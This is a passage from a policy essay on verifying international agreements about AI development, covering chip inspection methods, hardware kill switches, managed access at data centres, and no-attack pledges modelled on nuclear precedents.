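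The inspection methods that reveal the least are the least ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a data centre trusted by both sides, where inspectors could re-run training records, was one to six years away. Some AI chips already have security features for running confidential tests like those in the British pilot, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, and quotes earlier researchers who called the most demanding audits "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors visiting sites in person.

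An attacker could use some protective hardware as a weapon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that checks the chip's work. The processor could also enforce rules set by the chip's owner or by a vote among a group of states. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches for chips. Whoever gained control of such a switch could disable a data centre without bombing it, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

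Managed access lets a host hide what inspectors do not need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to cover sensitive displays, put away papers, log off computers and let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of opening them all. The IAEA's Additional Protocol has a similar clause. At a data centre, the host could cover network diagrams and security screens while inspectors counted the chips in a random sample of racks. This would protect much of what a saboteur wants, but hiding things arouses suspicion. Managed access also depends on everyone being careful, as the mistaken removal of design pages from Fordow in 2025 showed.

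Barring intelligence staff from serving as inspectors would reduce the temptation to misuse a visit. Resolution 1284's staffing rules for the inspectors in Iraq are the nearest precedent. AI inspectors could also face a waiting period before and after any government work. But the people best able to recognise a disguised training run probably work for AI companies or intelligence agencies, and inspectors would still want tips from spies to find hidden sites.

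A ban achieves little if the inspectorate hands its files to governments. The MIRI draft treaty from Scher and colleagues requires its technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, including inspection results, to the United States and China so that they can check compliance for themselves. Rivals that do not trust an international body may well insist on this. But every other member would then be sending its chip register to the two states best able to attack it, and the same draft would allow either to attack on its own judgement.

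The IAEA already separates its findings from enforcement, but Israel still cited the Board's finding in June 2025. An inspectorate could go further and publish only whether a state was complying, which would give an attacker no details of its sites. But a bare verdict of non-compliance is very easy to quote and gives others no evidence to judge. Grossi's full report at least gave Iran something to quote in reply. It might be better to publish the reasoning, withhold the site details, and require any adverse finding to state prominently what inspectors had not found, though governments could still quote it selectively.

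Of these designs, only a no-attack pledge deals directly with what a government does after reading a report. India and Pakistan signed one on 31 December 1988. Each promised not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, directly or indirectly, or encourage others to do so. They have exchanged lists of these sites, with their latitude and longitude, on 1 January every year since 1992, including after the fighting of 1999. The lists could be used to choose targets, but the pledge makes sharing them tolerable.

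The agreement has no inspectors, so it has never been tested by an adverse finding. It may also have held more because of deterrence than because of the promise, since both countries have had nuclear weapons for most of the time it has been in force and neither wants radioactive fallout near its border. A small country that hosts data centres could not retaliate in the same way. A pledge would protect it better if other governments promised to punish any violator, for example by cutting off the attacker's supply of chips, though this would do little to deter a country that makes its own.

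If the pledge protected only states that were keeping the AI agreement, an attacker could claim that an adverse finding had released it from its promise, as the United States argued in 2003 that Iraq's breach had ended the ceasefire. A pledge that protected every site open to inspectors, whatever they found there, would prevent that claim and give even a suspected state a reason to keep admitting them. But it would also protect a state caught cheating for as long as that state let inspectors watch, so governments that regard superintelligence as a mortal danger would be reluctant to sign it.
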